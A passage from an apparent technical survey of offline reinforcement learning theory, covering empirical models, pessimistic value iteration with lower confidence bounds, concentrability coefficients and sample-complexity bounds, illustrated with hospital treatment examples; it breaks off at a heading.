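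A problem with S = 1,000 states and A = 10 actions has S²A = 10 million transition probabilities. Li and colleagues show that a program can find a nearly optimal policy from far fewer than S²A records if the data cover that policy well, even when, in their words, "model estimation is completely off". The program needs accurate values of P̂V̂ at the state-action pairs that matter, and it can get them even when most of the individual probabilities in P̂ are wrong.

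### Sets of plausible models

Another way to allow for model error is to consider many transition models at once. Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Minimax Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an uncertainty set around P̂ and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set. They define the set separately for each pair, which keeps the computation manageable. For a pair with no records, they set the reward to zero and assume the action returns the program to the same state. Choosing that action then only delays later rewards, so it never looks better than the alternatives, whereas under the 1/S filler it can.

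An obvious requirement is that the set contain the true model with high probability. A policy's worst-case value over the set is then no higher than its true value. Wang and colleagues first meet this requirement with the set of all distributions within total variation distance √(S log(SA/δ)/(8n)) of P̂. The radius contains the factor S for the same reason that Weissman's bound does. To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best, this method needs an amount of data proportional to S²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) times a coefficient that measures coverage.

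They then point out that the set doesn't need to contain the true model, as long as the worst-case value over the set is a lower bound, or nearly one, on the value under the true model. For their second set, they measure the distance between a candidate distribution q and P̂ by the chi-square divergence, Σ_s′ (q(s′) − P̂(s′))²/P̂(s′), and use a radius of R = 48 log(4N/δ)/n.

This divergence is infinite if q gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under P̂. In the example with 50 equally likely next states, about seven are missing from the records, so the true distribution is outside the set whatever the radius. But the lowest expected value over the set is roughly P̂V − √(R · Var(V)), where Var(V) is the variance of V under P̂. The subtracted amount is proportional to the standard deviation of V and to 1/√n, like the main term in Bernstein's inequality, and it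 does not grow with S.

With the second set, the required data fall to the order of S/((1 − γ)³ε²), again times the coverage coefficient. This is a reduction by a factor of S/(1 − γ), which is 5,000 for 50 states and γ = 0.99. The rate matches the known lower limit for any method, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the guarantee holds only above a minimum dataset size, which is inversely proportional to the square of the probability of the rarest pair in the data distribution. If that pair accounts for one record in 10,000, this factor alone is 100 million. The analysis by Li and colleagues has no such threshold.

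Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a random problem with 30 states and 20 actions and on a small grid where the program must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The method approached the best policy about as fast as the algorithm of Li and colleagues. Planning with P̂ alone needed much more data and sometimes settled on a worse policy. Both problems are small enough to count every state-action pair exactly, so the tests do not show how well the method works in large state spaces.

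### From one-step errors to the value of a policy

The bounds so far concern a single transition, but following a policy involves many, and an early error affects everything that follows. The telescoping lemma, also called the simulation lemma, adds up these effects. Kim and Oh prove a version adapted from earlier work on model-based offline learning.

Fix a policy π. Let V^π be its true value from the starting state and V̂^π its value in the empirical model. Imagine a mixed process in which the first j transitions follow P̂ and all later ones follow P, and let W_j be the value of π in this process. Then W₀ = V^π, and W_j approaches V̂^π as j grows. The total gap is the sum of the changes from one process to the next:

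V̂^π − V^π = Σ_j (W_{j+1} − W_j), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

The processes behind W_j and W_{j+1} are identical until the program takes action a_j in state s_j. The next transition then follows P in one process and P̂ in the other, and from there on both follow P. They therefore differ only in the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ^(j+1):

W_{j+1} − W_j = γ^(j+1) E[((P̂ − P)V^π)(s_j, a_j)]

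The expectation is over the pairs that π reaches at step j in the empirical model. The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each pair, with step j weighted by (1 − γ)γ^j so that the shares add up to 1. Summing over all steps gives

V̂^π − V^π = γ/(1 − γ) · E[((P̂ − P)V^π)(s, a)]

where (s, a) now follows the occupancy of π in the empirical model. This is an exact identity. Exchanging the roles of the two models gives another, which uses the estimated value function V̂^π and the occupancy in the real environment. The second form suits a learned policy, since the leave-one-out argument controls (P̂ − P)V̂.

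If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, values have a range of at most R_max/(1 − γ). The one-step error is then at most this range times the total variation distance, so

|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ γR_max/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(P̂, P)]

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other from how much a single wrong transition can change the value. Kim and Oh state the bound for rewards between −R_max and R_max. Values then have twice the range they would have with rewards between 0 and R_max, so the constant should be twice as large.

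At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the average error is multiplied by 9,900. An average total variation distance of 0.01 therefore gives a bound of 99, while the largest possible value is 100. The bound may guarantee almost nothing about a policy's value, even if the model gets every distribution right to within one percentage point.

The actual error in value can be nearly as large. Suppose a treated patient earns a reward of 1 for each week in good health and has a 1 per cent chance each week of a permanent relapse, after which the reward is 0. With 100 records of weeks that began in good health, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains a relapse. The empirical model then gives relapse a probability of zero. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the treatment's estimated value is 100, while its true value is about 50. The gap is this large, even though the total variation distance is only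 0.01, because the same error recurs every week.

If the misplaced 1 per cent of probability had instead gone to a state worth only 5 less than good health, the identity would give a gap of about 5. The bound would still be 99, because total variation does not depend on how much the next states differ in value.

The same difference affects how many records a guarantee requires. Suppose V^π lies between 0 and 100, its one-step standard deviation is 5, and we want to estimate the value of one fixed policy to within 10. At γ = 0.99, the average one-step error must then be at most about 0.1. With L = 3.7, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million records per pair, and Bernstein's requires about 20,500. Both figures assume that the errors at all pairs have the same sign. If a policy is fixed in advance and visits many different pairs, independent sampling errors partly cancel, so fewer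 records are often enough. Errors cancel less for a policy chosen for its high estimated value, because such a policy tends to visit pairs whose errors raise the estimate.

The total variation version is cruder, but the distance at each state-action pair does not depend on the policy. A bound that holds at all pairs therefore covers every policy, including one selected after looking at the data. The program can also compute the policy's occupancy in the empirical model by simulating the policy there.

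An average error of 0.01 can come from a small error at every state-action pair or from a large error at a few. A policy may spend 1 per cent of its discounted time at pairs with no records, where the only available bound on the total variation distance is 1. The bound on the error in the policy's value is then at least 99, even if the model is perfect at every other pair.

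## Subtracting the error bound from the estimated value

A program that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. To correct for this, it can subtract an error bound from each estimate and choose the action with the highest result.

The two-action example from Chen and colleagues shows why a correction is necessary. The bad action has only one record, yet a program that picks the action with the higher average reward chooses it with probability at least 0.075, no matter how many records the good action has. Half the time, the good action's average falls below its true mean of 1. With normally distributed noise, the bad action's single reward is at least 1 with probability above 0.15. These events are independent, and the program chooses the bad action whenever both happen. Choosing the bad action lowers the expected reward by 1, so the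 expected loss is also at least 0.075.

### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Let r̄(a) be the average recorded reward of action a, n(a) its count and A the number of actions. The lower-confidence-bound rule, or LCB rule, chooses the action with the highest value of r̄(a) − b(a), where the penalty is

b(a) = √(2 log(4A/δ) / n(a))

This penalty is half the width of a confidence interval. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, an average of n rewards differs from its true mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ/(2A) and solving for t gives the formula. The probabilities of such errors then add up to at most δ/2 across all A actions. Chen and colleagues allot the other half of δ to the chance that the dataset contains unusually few records of the best action.

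With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.32 for an action with 100 records and 3.19 for an action with one. If both averages equalled the true means, the lower bounds would be 0.68 for the good action and −3.19 for the bad one. The program chooses the bad action only if its single reward exceeds the good action's average by at least 2.87. The probability of this is about 0.006 per cent, compared with 16 per cent when the program uses the averages alone.

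The rule also comes with a guarantee. Let r(a) be the true mean reward of action a, a* the best action and â the action that the rule selects. Suppose every average lies within its penalty of the true mean. Then

r(a*) ≤ r̄(a*) + b(a*) = [r̄(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)

≤ [r̄(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)

≤ r(â) + 2b(a*)

The first line uses the upper end of the best action's confidence interval. The second line holds because â has the highest lower bound, and the third because no action's lower bound exceeds its true mean. The loss r(a*) − r(â) is therefore at most 2b(a*), twice the best action's penalty.

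With 100 records of the good action, this limit is 0.64. The only possible losses in the example are 0 and 1, so the rule chooses correctly whenever the limit is below 1, and 41 records of the good action are enough for that. Without penalties, the same reasoning limits the loss only to b(a*) + b(â). If â is the action with one record, this limit is 3.5, which guarantees nothing because the loss is never more than 1.

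Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) call the inequality a folklore result in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and point out that it does not depend on the structure of the problem. The inequality also holds with any other action in place of a*. If the best treatment has five records and a slightly worse one has 5,000, the rule may not select the best treatment, but it will select a treatment at least nearly as good as the one with 5,000.

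### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

In a problem with many states, an action's value also depends on what happens afterwards, so the program has to allow for error in the transition model. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty at every step of value iteration. Their analysis covers problems with a fixed number of steps and any penalty that bounds the error of each update with high probability. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, worked out a version for discounted problems in which the penalty depends on the visitation count. They named it VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it runs as follows:

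1. Count the records of each pair and compute the empirical model P̂, using the filler 1/S for pairs with no records.
2. Set Q̂(s, a) = 0 for every pair and V̂(s) = 0 for every state.
3. For every pair, replace Q̂(s, a) with max{r(s, a) + γP̂V̂ − b(s, a), 0}.
4. For every state, set V̂(s) to the largest Q̂(s, a) over the available actions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle.
6. Return the policy π̂ that takes the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) in each state.

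Apart from the penalty and the floor at zero in step 3, this is ordinary value iteration on the empirical model. Each round still multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With N = 10,000 and γ = 0.99, about 1,375 rounds bring every estimate within 1/N of its final value.

A penalty based only on the count has the form

b(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · min{√(L/n(s, a)), 1}

where L collects the logarithm and the constants. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the range of the value function. It also serves as the cap on the penalty, since the error in P̂V̂ cannot exceed it. Chen and colleagues prefer a Bernstein penalty, which is smaller when the possible next states have similar values.

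The error bound for a pair with no records equals its cap. Since r(s, a) + γP̂V̂ is never more than 1/(1 − γ), subtracting the cap leaves at most zero, and step 3 sets the pair's value to zero. The filler 1/S then has no effect, and an untried treatment gets the lowest possible value instead of a chance to rank first.

This can produce ties. If every action in a state has a value of zero, step 6 does not determine which one to take, and an arbitrary choice could be an action that nobody has tried. The original version by Rashidinejad and colleagues avoids this by starting from the most frequently recorded action in each state. It changes the action only when a new one raises the state's lower bound.

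Such ties are more likely than they may seem, because the program subtracts the penalty again at every future step. Take a problem with 10,000 pairs, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. If V̂ were independent of the records, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound would allow L ≈ 6.4. The penalty would then be 100 for pairs with up to six records, 25 at 100 records and 2.5 at 10,000 records. Now suppose one action keeps a patient in good health forever and earns a reward of 1 each week, so its true value is 100. With a penalty b below 1, step 3 settles at 100(1 − b). With a penalty of 1 or more, it settles at zero. At 10,000 records the lower bound is still zero, and it rises above zero only after about 64,500. At a million records it reaches 75. (A Bernstein penalty would be far smaller here, because the next state never varies.)

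V̂ depends on the records, so Rashidinejad and colleagues use a separate part of the dataset in each round. Their proof also uses a much larger constant, L = 2000 log(2(T + 1)SA/δ), where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 states, ten actions, 10,000 records and their choice of δ = 1/N, L is about 52,000. The penalty would then exceed the value of every state-action pair, even if all the records were of a single pair. The theory shows how the penalty should change with the count, but in practice its overall size is a setting to tune.

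### Why only the optimal policy's counts matter

The proof of VI-LCB's guarantee follows the same plan as the three-line proof. Suppose that γ|(P̂ − P)V̂| ≤ b(s, a) at every state-action pair, and ignore the small error left after finitely many rounds.

The first part of the proof shows that Q̂ is a lower bound on the true value of the learned policy π̂. Where Q̂(s, a) is zero, this is immediate, because rewards are never negative. Elsewhere, the penalty outweighs the model error, so

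Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γP̂V̂ − b(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γPV̂

The true value of the same pair is Q^π̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γPV^π̂. The gap Q^π̂ − Q̂ at this pair is therefore at least γ times the average gap V^π̂ − V̂ at the next state. Let m be the smallest gap over all pairs. The gap at every next state is at least m, so m ≥ γm. Since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative. V̂ is therefore a lower bound on the learned policy's expected return in the real environment.

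The second part compares V̂ with the value of the optimal policy π*. In each state, V̂(s) is at least the estimate for the optimal action, a = π*(s). That estimate can be too low by one penalty for the subtraction and another for the error in P̂:

V̂(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γPV̂ − 2b(s, a)

Subtracting this from V*(s) = r(s, a) + γPV* gives

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2b(s, a) + γP(V* − V̂)

The last term is the same gap one step later, so the inequality applies to it again, and so on along the path that the optimal policy takes. The total is a discounted sum of penalties. Since V̂ is no higher than the true value of π̂, the loss obeys

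V* − V^π̂ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · E[b(s, a)]

where both values are averages over the starting state and (s, a) follows the occupancy of the optimal policy in the real environment.

This bound does not include the pairs that the learned policy visits. To explain why, Jin and colleagues split the loss into errors along the learned policy's path and errors along the optimal policy's path. Without penalties, the errors along the learned policy's path are the main danger, because the program chose that path using the same data and therefore favours overestimated pairs. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. With sufficient penalties, no pair has an estimate above its true one-step update, so these errors can no longer add to the loss, and only the errors along the optimal policy's path remain. The optimal policy depends on the environment, not the data, so it has no tendency to pass through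 overestimated pairs. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can eliminate this remaining part of the loss, which they call intrinsic uncertainty.

A dataset can therefore contain hundreds of barely tested treatments without weakening the guarantee much, as long as it has enough records of the best treatment in each state that a well-treated patient passes through. The extra treatments affect the guarantee only through the logarithm in L.

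The bound is useful only if the records cover nearly all the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits. At γ = 0.99 the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 200, so an average penalty of 0.05 guarantees a loss of at most 10 on a scale of 100. If the optimal policy spends 1 per cent of its discounted time at pairs with no records, where the penalty is 100, those pairs alone add 0.01 × 100 × 200 = 200 to the bound, twice the largest possible loss. The learned policy may still do well relative to other policies, because Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for comparison with any policy. If the records cover a good but imperfect treatment protocol thoroughly, the learned policy will do at least nearly as well as that protocol.

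### Do greedy and optimistic rules do any worse?

These results show that pessimism works when the data contain good behaviour. It is less clear whether pessimism is the best use of the counts. Xiao and colleagues study this question in multi-armed bandits, which are problems with a single state. They consider every rule that adds α/√n(a) to each action's average and picks the action with the highest total. A negative α gives the pessimistic LCB rule, α = 0 gives the greedy rule that compares only the averages, and a positive α gives the optimistic rule that online programs use to explore.

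The analysis fixes the counts and considers the worst case over possible rewards, so the best action may be the one with the fewest records. No rule can then guarantee an expected loss below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count of any action. Every rule in the family comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, provided the absolute value of α is at most the usual confidence constant. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore about equally good in the worst case.

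The two-action example shows how this can be. Keep the counts at 100 and 1, but consider both possibilities for which action is the good one. With penalties or bonuses of 0.32 and 3.19, the chances of a wrong choice are:

| Rule | Good action has 100 records | Good action has one record |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.006% | 97% |
| Greedy | 16% | 16% |
| Optimistic | 97% | 0.006% |

The pessimistic and optimistic rules are mirror images, and the greedy rule has the lowest worst case of the three.

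This is consistent with the greedy rule's failure in Chen and colleagues' example. Chen and colleagues, like Rashidinejad and colleagues, judge a rule by its worst case among problems where the best action makes up at least a certain share of the records, which excludes the right-hand column of the table. The dispute over pessimism is therefore largely about whether the people who collected the data tended to choose well.

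Xiao and colleagues also prove that no offline rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem separately, although online bandit theory has rules that do so, at least in the limit of many trials. With two actions, a rule biased towards one of them rarely goes wrong when that action is better. Any single rule has to handle both the case where the first action is better and the case where the second is. In at least one of these cases, its loss exceeds that of the suitably biased rule by a factor that grows without limit as the counts rise.

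In this analysis, the pessimistic rule wins on more problems than it loses. Suppose that five of ten actions have plentiful records and the other five have one each. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action is among the five with plentiful records. The optimistic rule needs plentiful records of every action worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. There are 252 ways to choose the five well-recorded actions, and the pessimistic rule has the smaller upper bound on its loss in at least 251 of them. With only two actions, each rule has the advantage half the time. Simulations showed the same pattern for actual losses. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule beat both other rules approached 100 per cent.

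Xiao and colleagues single out pessimism using a criterion that weights each problem by its difficulty. They measure difficulty by the error of a good estimate of the best action's mean reward, made when the best action is already known. This error reflects how much the data reveal about that action. They divide a rule's loss by this error and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case ratio. For the LCB rule, the ratio never exceeds a constant times √(log N), where N is the total number of records. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio exceeds this bound by an arbitrarily large factor on some datasets.

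This criterion nearly restates the bound 2b(a*), which is small when the best action has many records. It allows large losses when the best action has few records, which is when pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as a characterisation of pessimism and leave open which rule a program should use when the data contain little information about the best action.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, in a problem with one state, picking the most frequent action works better than the LCB rule if the best action makes up more than half of the data. If each record has a two-thirds chance of showing the best action, the expected loss from picking the most frequent action is at most 0.3 per cent of the reward range with 100 records and 0.001 per cent with 200. The guaranteed bound on the LCB rule's loss shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of records. A very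 large penalty would make the LCB rule pick the most frequent action, but no single setting of the penalty is optimal both in this case and when the best action is in the minority.

The advantage of copying disappears when there are several states. Physicians may choose correctly for most patients but usually choose wrongly for those with one illness. Copying the majority repeats that mistake no matter how many records there are, whereas the LCB rule can correct it using the minority of records that show the better treatment. For problems with several states and one decision per patient, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule has the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the share of good decisions in the data.

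### Averaging over possible models

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) challenges this approach more directly. It argues that a program should maximise its average reward over all the models that fit the data, and keep learning after deployment.

Ni and colleagues' illustration has two actions. The dataset records only the first, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. At test time the program makes 100 choices in a row and sees the result of each. The researchers trained a set of reward models, whose predictions disagreed about ten times as much for the unseen action as for the recorded one. With a large enough penalty on this disagreement, the program chose the recorded action all 100 times, whatever the unseen action paid. Without a penalty, it learned to try the unseen action briefly and then keep whichever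 action was better. It earned slightly less than the penalized program when the unseen action was worse and clearly more when it was better.

The benefit comes from being able to switch actions. Suppose the unseen action's chance of giving a reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A program that must commit to one action has an expected reward of 0.5 per choice with either. If it could find out at once which action is better, its expected reward would be 0.625. Brief experimentation gains most of that difference if enough choices remain afterwards.

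Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY on this principle. It trains 100 transition models, draws one at random for each simulated run, and trains a policy with memory so that the policy can adapt to the model drawn. They tested it on 33 datasets from simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or move through a maze. It beat the previous best mean score on seven datasets, but only three of these gains were statistically significant. On the main set of running tasks, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On the maze tasks, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best of the other methods that learn a transition model.

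NEUBAY's results across datasets partly match the two-action illustration. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage.

Ni and colleagues also added penalties to NEUBAY and changed nothing else, which is a cleaner test than comparing different algorithms. On the main running tasks, small penalties changed the average score by less than one point, while the largest cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one hopping task with medium-quality data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the maze tasks where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0. A user therefore needs to know which kind of dataset they have. Ni and colleagues chose two other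 settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this kind of benchmark, but a hospital could not do that.

### The pessimist's reply

A defender of pessimism can point out that NEUBAY's advantage in the two-action problem depends on trying an action absent from the dataset. People often use offline learning because such trials are dangerous. If the unseen action is a drug that physicians avoided, even a brief experiment could harm a patient. Ni and colleagues accept this point and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

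Averaging over models also requires some belief about the unseen action that the data cannot supply. In the illustration, the predictions for that action reflect how the models happened to generalise from records of the other one. If they had all been too high, the program would have tried the action without good grounds. By contrast, a lower bound of zero for an unseen pair requires only that rewards are never negative.

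NEUBAY removes the penalty but still needs to measure uncertainty, because it ends each simulated run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This keeps it from planning far into regions without data. When Ni and colleagues made the cut-off stricter, the simulated runs became shorter and the scores fell sharply, because the program relied more on its own overestimated values.

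Unlike the greedy and averaged estimates, the pessimistic estimate V̂ is a lower bound on the learned policy's true value if the penalties are large enough. A hospital can therefore compare it with the results of current practice before adopting the policy. But with long horizons and count-based penalties, V̂ may be zero even for an excellent policy, in which case it gives the hospital no evidence that the policy is safe.

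## Coverage: whether the data contain what a good policy needs

With penalties in place, a program's loss depends on the average penalty over the pairs that the optimal policy visits. Anyone with the dataset can compute the penalty at each pair from its count, but the average is harder to find because nobody knows in advance which pairs the optimal policy visits.

Coverage therefore differs from a count, which describes a single pair and comes directly from the data. Coverage compares the data distribution d^b(s, a), the probability that a record shows the pair (s, a), with the occupancy d^π(s, a) of some policy π. The records give an estimate of d^b, but d^π depends on the unknown transition probabilities and, for the optimal policy, on the solution to the problem itself. For example, a million records of a treatment that no good physician would choose produce a high count but don't improve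 the coverage of a good policy.

### From the data distribution to the counts

If the N records are independent draws from d^b, the count of a pair has mean N·d^b(s, a) and a standard deviation of at most the square root of that mean. With 10,000 records and d^b = 0.01, the count is about 100, give or take 10. The approximation n(s, a) ≈ N·d^b(s, a) is poor for rare pairs. A pair with an expected count of 1 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing.

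For a single pair chosen in advance, Chen and colleagues use a bound under which the count is at least half its expected value with probability at least 1 − exp(−N·d^b/8). An expected count of 24 thus gives at least 12 records with 95 per cent probability. They also prove a version for all pairs at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair satisfies

max{n(s, a), (2/3) log(SN/δ)} ≥ N·d^b(s, a)/12

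With 1,000 states, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term is about 12.7, so the inequality is informative only for pairs with an expected count above about 153. For a pair with an expected count of 1,200, it guarantees at least 100 records. This bound is very conservative, since the standard deviation of that count is only about 32. However, the constants do not affect how the required data grow with problem size.

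### Three versions of concentrability

A concentrability coefficient summarises coverage as the largest ratio of a policy's occupancy to the data distribution. Theorists use three main versions:

- *All-policy concentrability* is the maximum of d^π(s, a)/d^b(s, a) over all pairs and all policies.
- *Single-policy concentrability*, C*, is the maximum of d*(s, a)/d^b(s, a) over all pairs, where d* is the occupancy of the optimal policy.
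- *Clipped concentrability* replaces d*(s, a) in C* with the smaller of d*(s, a) and 1/S.

A ratio of 0/0 counts as zero, and a positive number divided by zero counts as infinite.

Suppose a clinic makes one decision per patient, so a policy's occupancy is the share of patients in each illness-treatment pair. Of future patients, 90 per cent will have a common illness with only one treatment. The other 10 per cent will have a rare illness that can be treated with a standard treatment or a new drug. The records come from a specialist hospital that sees mostly the rare illness.

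| Pair | d^b | Expected count, N = 1,000 | Ratio if the standard treatment is better | Ratio if the new drug is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common illness, only treatment | 0.30 | 300 | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 0.9/0.3 = 3 |
| Rare illness, standard treatment | 0.69 | 690 | 0.1/0.69 = 0.14 | 0 |
| Rare illness, new drug | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0.1/0.01 = 10 |

All-policy concentrability is 10, because some policy gives the new drug to every patient with the rare illness. C* is 3 if the standard treatment is better and 10 if the new drug is better. C* can therefore differ even when the dataset and its counts are the same, and the user can't tell which value applies without knowing the best treatment. If the hospital had never used the new drug, all-policy concentrability would be infinite, while C* would be about 3 if the standard treatment is better and infinite if the new drug is better.

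Clipping matters when the optimal policy spends much of its time in one state. The example has two states, so 1/S is 0.5. If the standard treatment is better, clipping cuts the ratio for the common illness from 3 to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, and this is the clipped coefficient. If the new drug is better, clipping leaves the coefficient at 10.

C* is never below 1, because both distributions add up to 1. The clipped coefficient can be as low as about 1/S. Li and colleagues give an example in which, with ten states, the optimal policy spends 99.1 per cent of its time in one state and 0.1 per cent in each of the others. The data contain only optimal actions, with 91 per cent of records from the main state and 1 per cent from each of the others. C* is then 1.09 and the clipped coefficient is 0.11. They caution that real data are seldom so conveniently structured.

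Some analyses make the stronger assumption that every reachable pair has at least some minimum probability d_m in the data. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, point out that 1/d_m is usually at least SA, the number of pairs. In the clinic, 1/d_m is 100, ten times the all-policy coefficient, because it does not take into account that no policy can give the new drug to more than 10 per cent of patients.

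### The number of records needed

For VI-LCB, the penalised form of value iteration, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average penalty under d*. Take the count-based penalty √(L/n)/(1 − γ), where L collects the logarithm and constants, and replace n with N·d^b:

loss ≲ 2/(1 − γ)² · Σ d*(s, a) √(L/(N·d^b(s, a)))

By the definition of C*, d^b(s, a) is at least d*(s, a)/C*, so each term of the sum is at most √(d*(s, a)·C*L/N). The optimal policy needs only one action per state, which leaves at most S terms. Since the occupancies add up to 1, their square roots add up to at most √S. Therefore

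loss ≲ 2/(1 − γ)² · √(S·C*·L/N)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a target loss ε shows that N must be of order S·C*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), apart from logarithms. A Bernstein penalty, which uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its range, removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The result is the rate that Li and colleagues prove:

N of order S·C*/((1 − γ)³ε²)

The same rate holds with the clipped coefficient C in place of C*. For pairs with occupancy above 1/S, C guarantees only that d^b is at least 1/(C·S). The occupancies of these pairs add up to at most 1, so their terms add up to at most √(S·C·L/N).

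The factor S arises because the program has to learn about only one action in each state. The number of other actions doesn't matter, since the penalties prevent the program from overrating poorly recorded ones. C* measures how thinly the data cover the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits. If those pairs appear a third as often in the data as they would under that policy, the program needs three times as many records. The factor 1/ε² follows from the square-root rule. Two of the three factors of 1/(1 − γ) arise because an error repeats over the effective horizon, which is squared when solving for N. The third comes from the variance.

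With 1,000 states, C* = 3, γ = 0.99 and a target loss of 2 on a scale of 100, the formula gives 750 million samples. Earlier analyses had worse rates or applied only to very large datasets. The original bound by Rashidinejad and colleagues contains 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which at this discount factor is 10,000 times the corresponding term in the formula. A variance-reduced variant of Q-learning reaches the better rate, but only once N exceeds a threshold on the order of S·C*/(1 − γ)⁵, or 30 trillion in this example. The result of Li and colleagues has no such threshold.

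No method can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove this with a family of problems in which S − 1 states each offer two actions. One action gives a slightly better chance of staying in the state and collecting more reward, and the program has to work out which. The proof has three parts:

1. The two chances of staying differ by an amount proportional to (1 − γ)²ε, and the chance of leaving is about 1 − γ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence per record is therefore of order ((1 − γ)²ε)²/(1 − γ) = (1 − γ)³ε², so identifying the better action takes about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) records.
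2. The program has to choose well in most of the S − 1 states, and records from one state reveal nothing about the better action in another.
3. Only one record in C comes from these states, where C is within a factor of two of C*. The rest come from a state that gives no information about the choice.

Multiplying the three quantities gives the same order as the upper bound.

Even when the upper and lower bounds match in order, they leave a wide range for the number of records needed. Li and colleagues' proofs work with constants of about 3 million for the upper bound and 1/25,088 for the lower. In the example, where the clipped coefficient is 3, the lower bound rules out a reliable method with fewer than about 30,000 records, and the guarantee for VI-LCB requires about 10¹⁷. The formula is useful for predicting how the required number changes when C* doubles, but a hospital can't use it to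 determine whether it has enough records.

VI-LCB doesn't need accurate estimates of the individual transition probabilities, so N can be smaller than their number, S²A. This happens only in large problems, where S·A exceeds C*/((1 − γ)³ε²). With ten actions, the example has 10 million transition probabilities, far fewer than the 750 million samples the formula gives. N would fall below S²A only with more than 75,000 states. With a million states, the formula gives 750 billion samples, compared with 10 trillion probabilities.

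### Better rates for expert data and easy problems

The lower bound of Chen and colleagues uses datasets with C* above 2, so it leaves room for faster learning from data that are close to optimal. For problems with several states and one decision per patient, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the loss of the LCB rule is of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

and that no method has a better rate, apart from logarithms. When C* = 1, only the second term remains, and the loss shrinks as 1/N.

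Data with C* = 1 contain only optimal actions, so noise in the recorded outcomes hardly matters, because the program has no recorded alternative to choose by mistake. It can go wrong only in states missing from the data. A state with probability p is missing from N records with probability (1 − p)^N, and p(1 − p)^N is never more than about 0.37/N. Summed over S states, this means that on average at most about 0.37·S/N of future patients are in missing states. With 100 states and 10,000 records, this is 0.37 per cent.

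With the same numbers, the two terms of the formula are equal at C* = 1.01. At C* = 2, the first term is 0.1, ten times the second. A hundred times as much data would cut the first term by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100, so a small share of non-optimal records is enough to bring back the slower rate.

For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the 1/N rate only when C* is below 1 + 1/N. When C* is between 1 + 1/N and about 1.1, their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they conjecture that value iteration with lower confidence bounds achieves the better rate in this range too.

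C* has another weakness as a summary: it is a maximum, so one badly covered pair determines it, however little that pair matters. Yin and Wang replace it with a sum over pairs. They consider problems with H steps and a dataset of m trajectories. Apart from logarithms and terms that shrink faster, their bound on the loss is

Σ_h Σ_(s,a) d*_h(s, a) · √(Var_h(s, a)/(m·d^b_h(s, a)))

Here d*_h is the probability of the pair at step h under the optimal policy, d^b_h is its probability in the data, and Var_h(s, a) is the variance of the sum of the reward and the next state's optimal value. A pair adds much to the bound only if the optimal policy visits it often, its outcomes vary widely, and the data rarely include it.

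Suppose that in the clinic the new drug is better, N = 1,000, and every outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. The new drug determines C* but adds only 0.016 to the bound, while the common illness adds 0.026. The bound includes errors in estimated value even where only one treatment is available. If the drug's results never varied, it would add nothing to the bound, although its ratio would still be 10.

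Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form for individual problems, not only for the worst problem in a class. Their upper bound implies the known worst-case rates and requires only that the data give positive probability to every pair the optimal policy visits. In fully deterministic problems, every variance is zero and the loss shrinks as 1/m. Li and colleagues note that the upper bound's worst-case rate is optimal only for target losses below about S·C*·d_min, where d_min is the smallest positive probability of any pair in the data. If S = 1,000, C* = 3 and d_min = 0.00001, the target has to be below about 0.03.

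### What a user can measure

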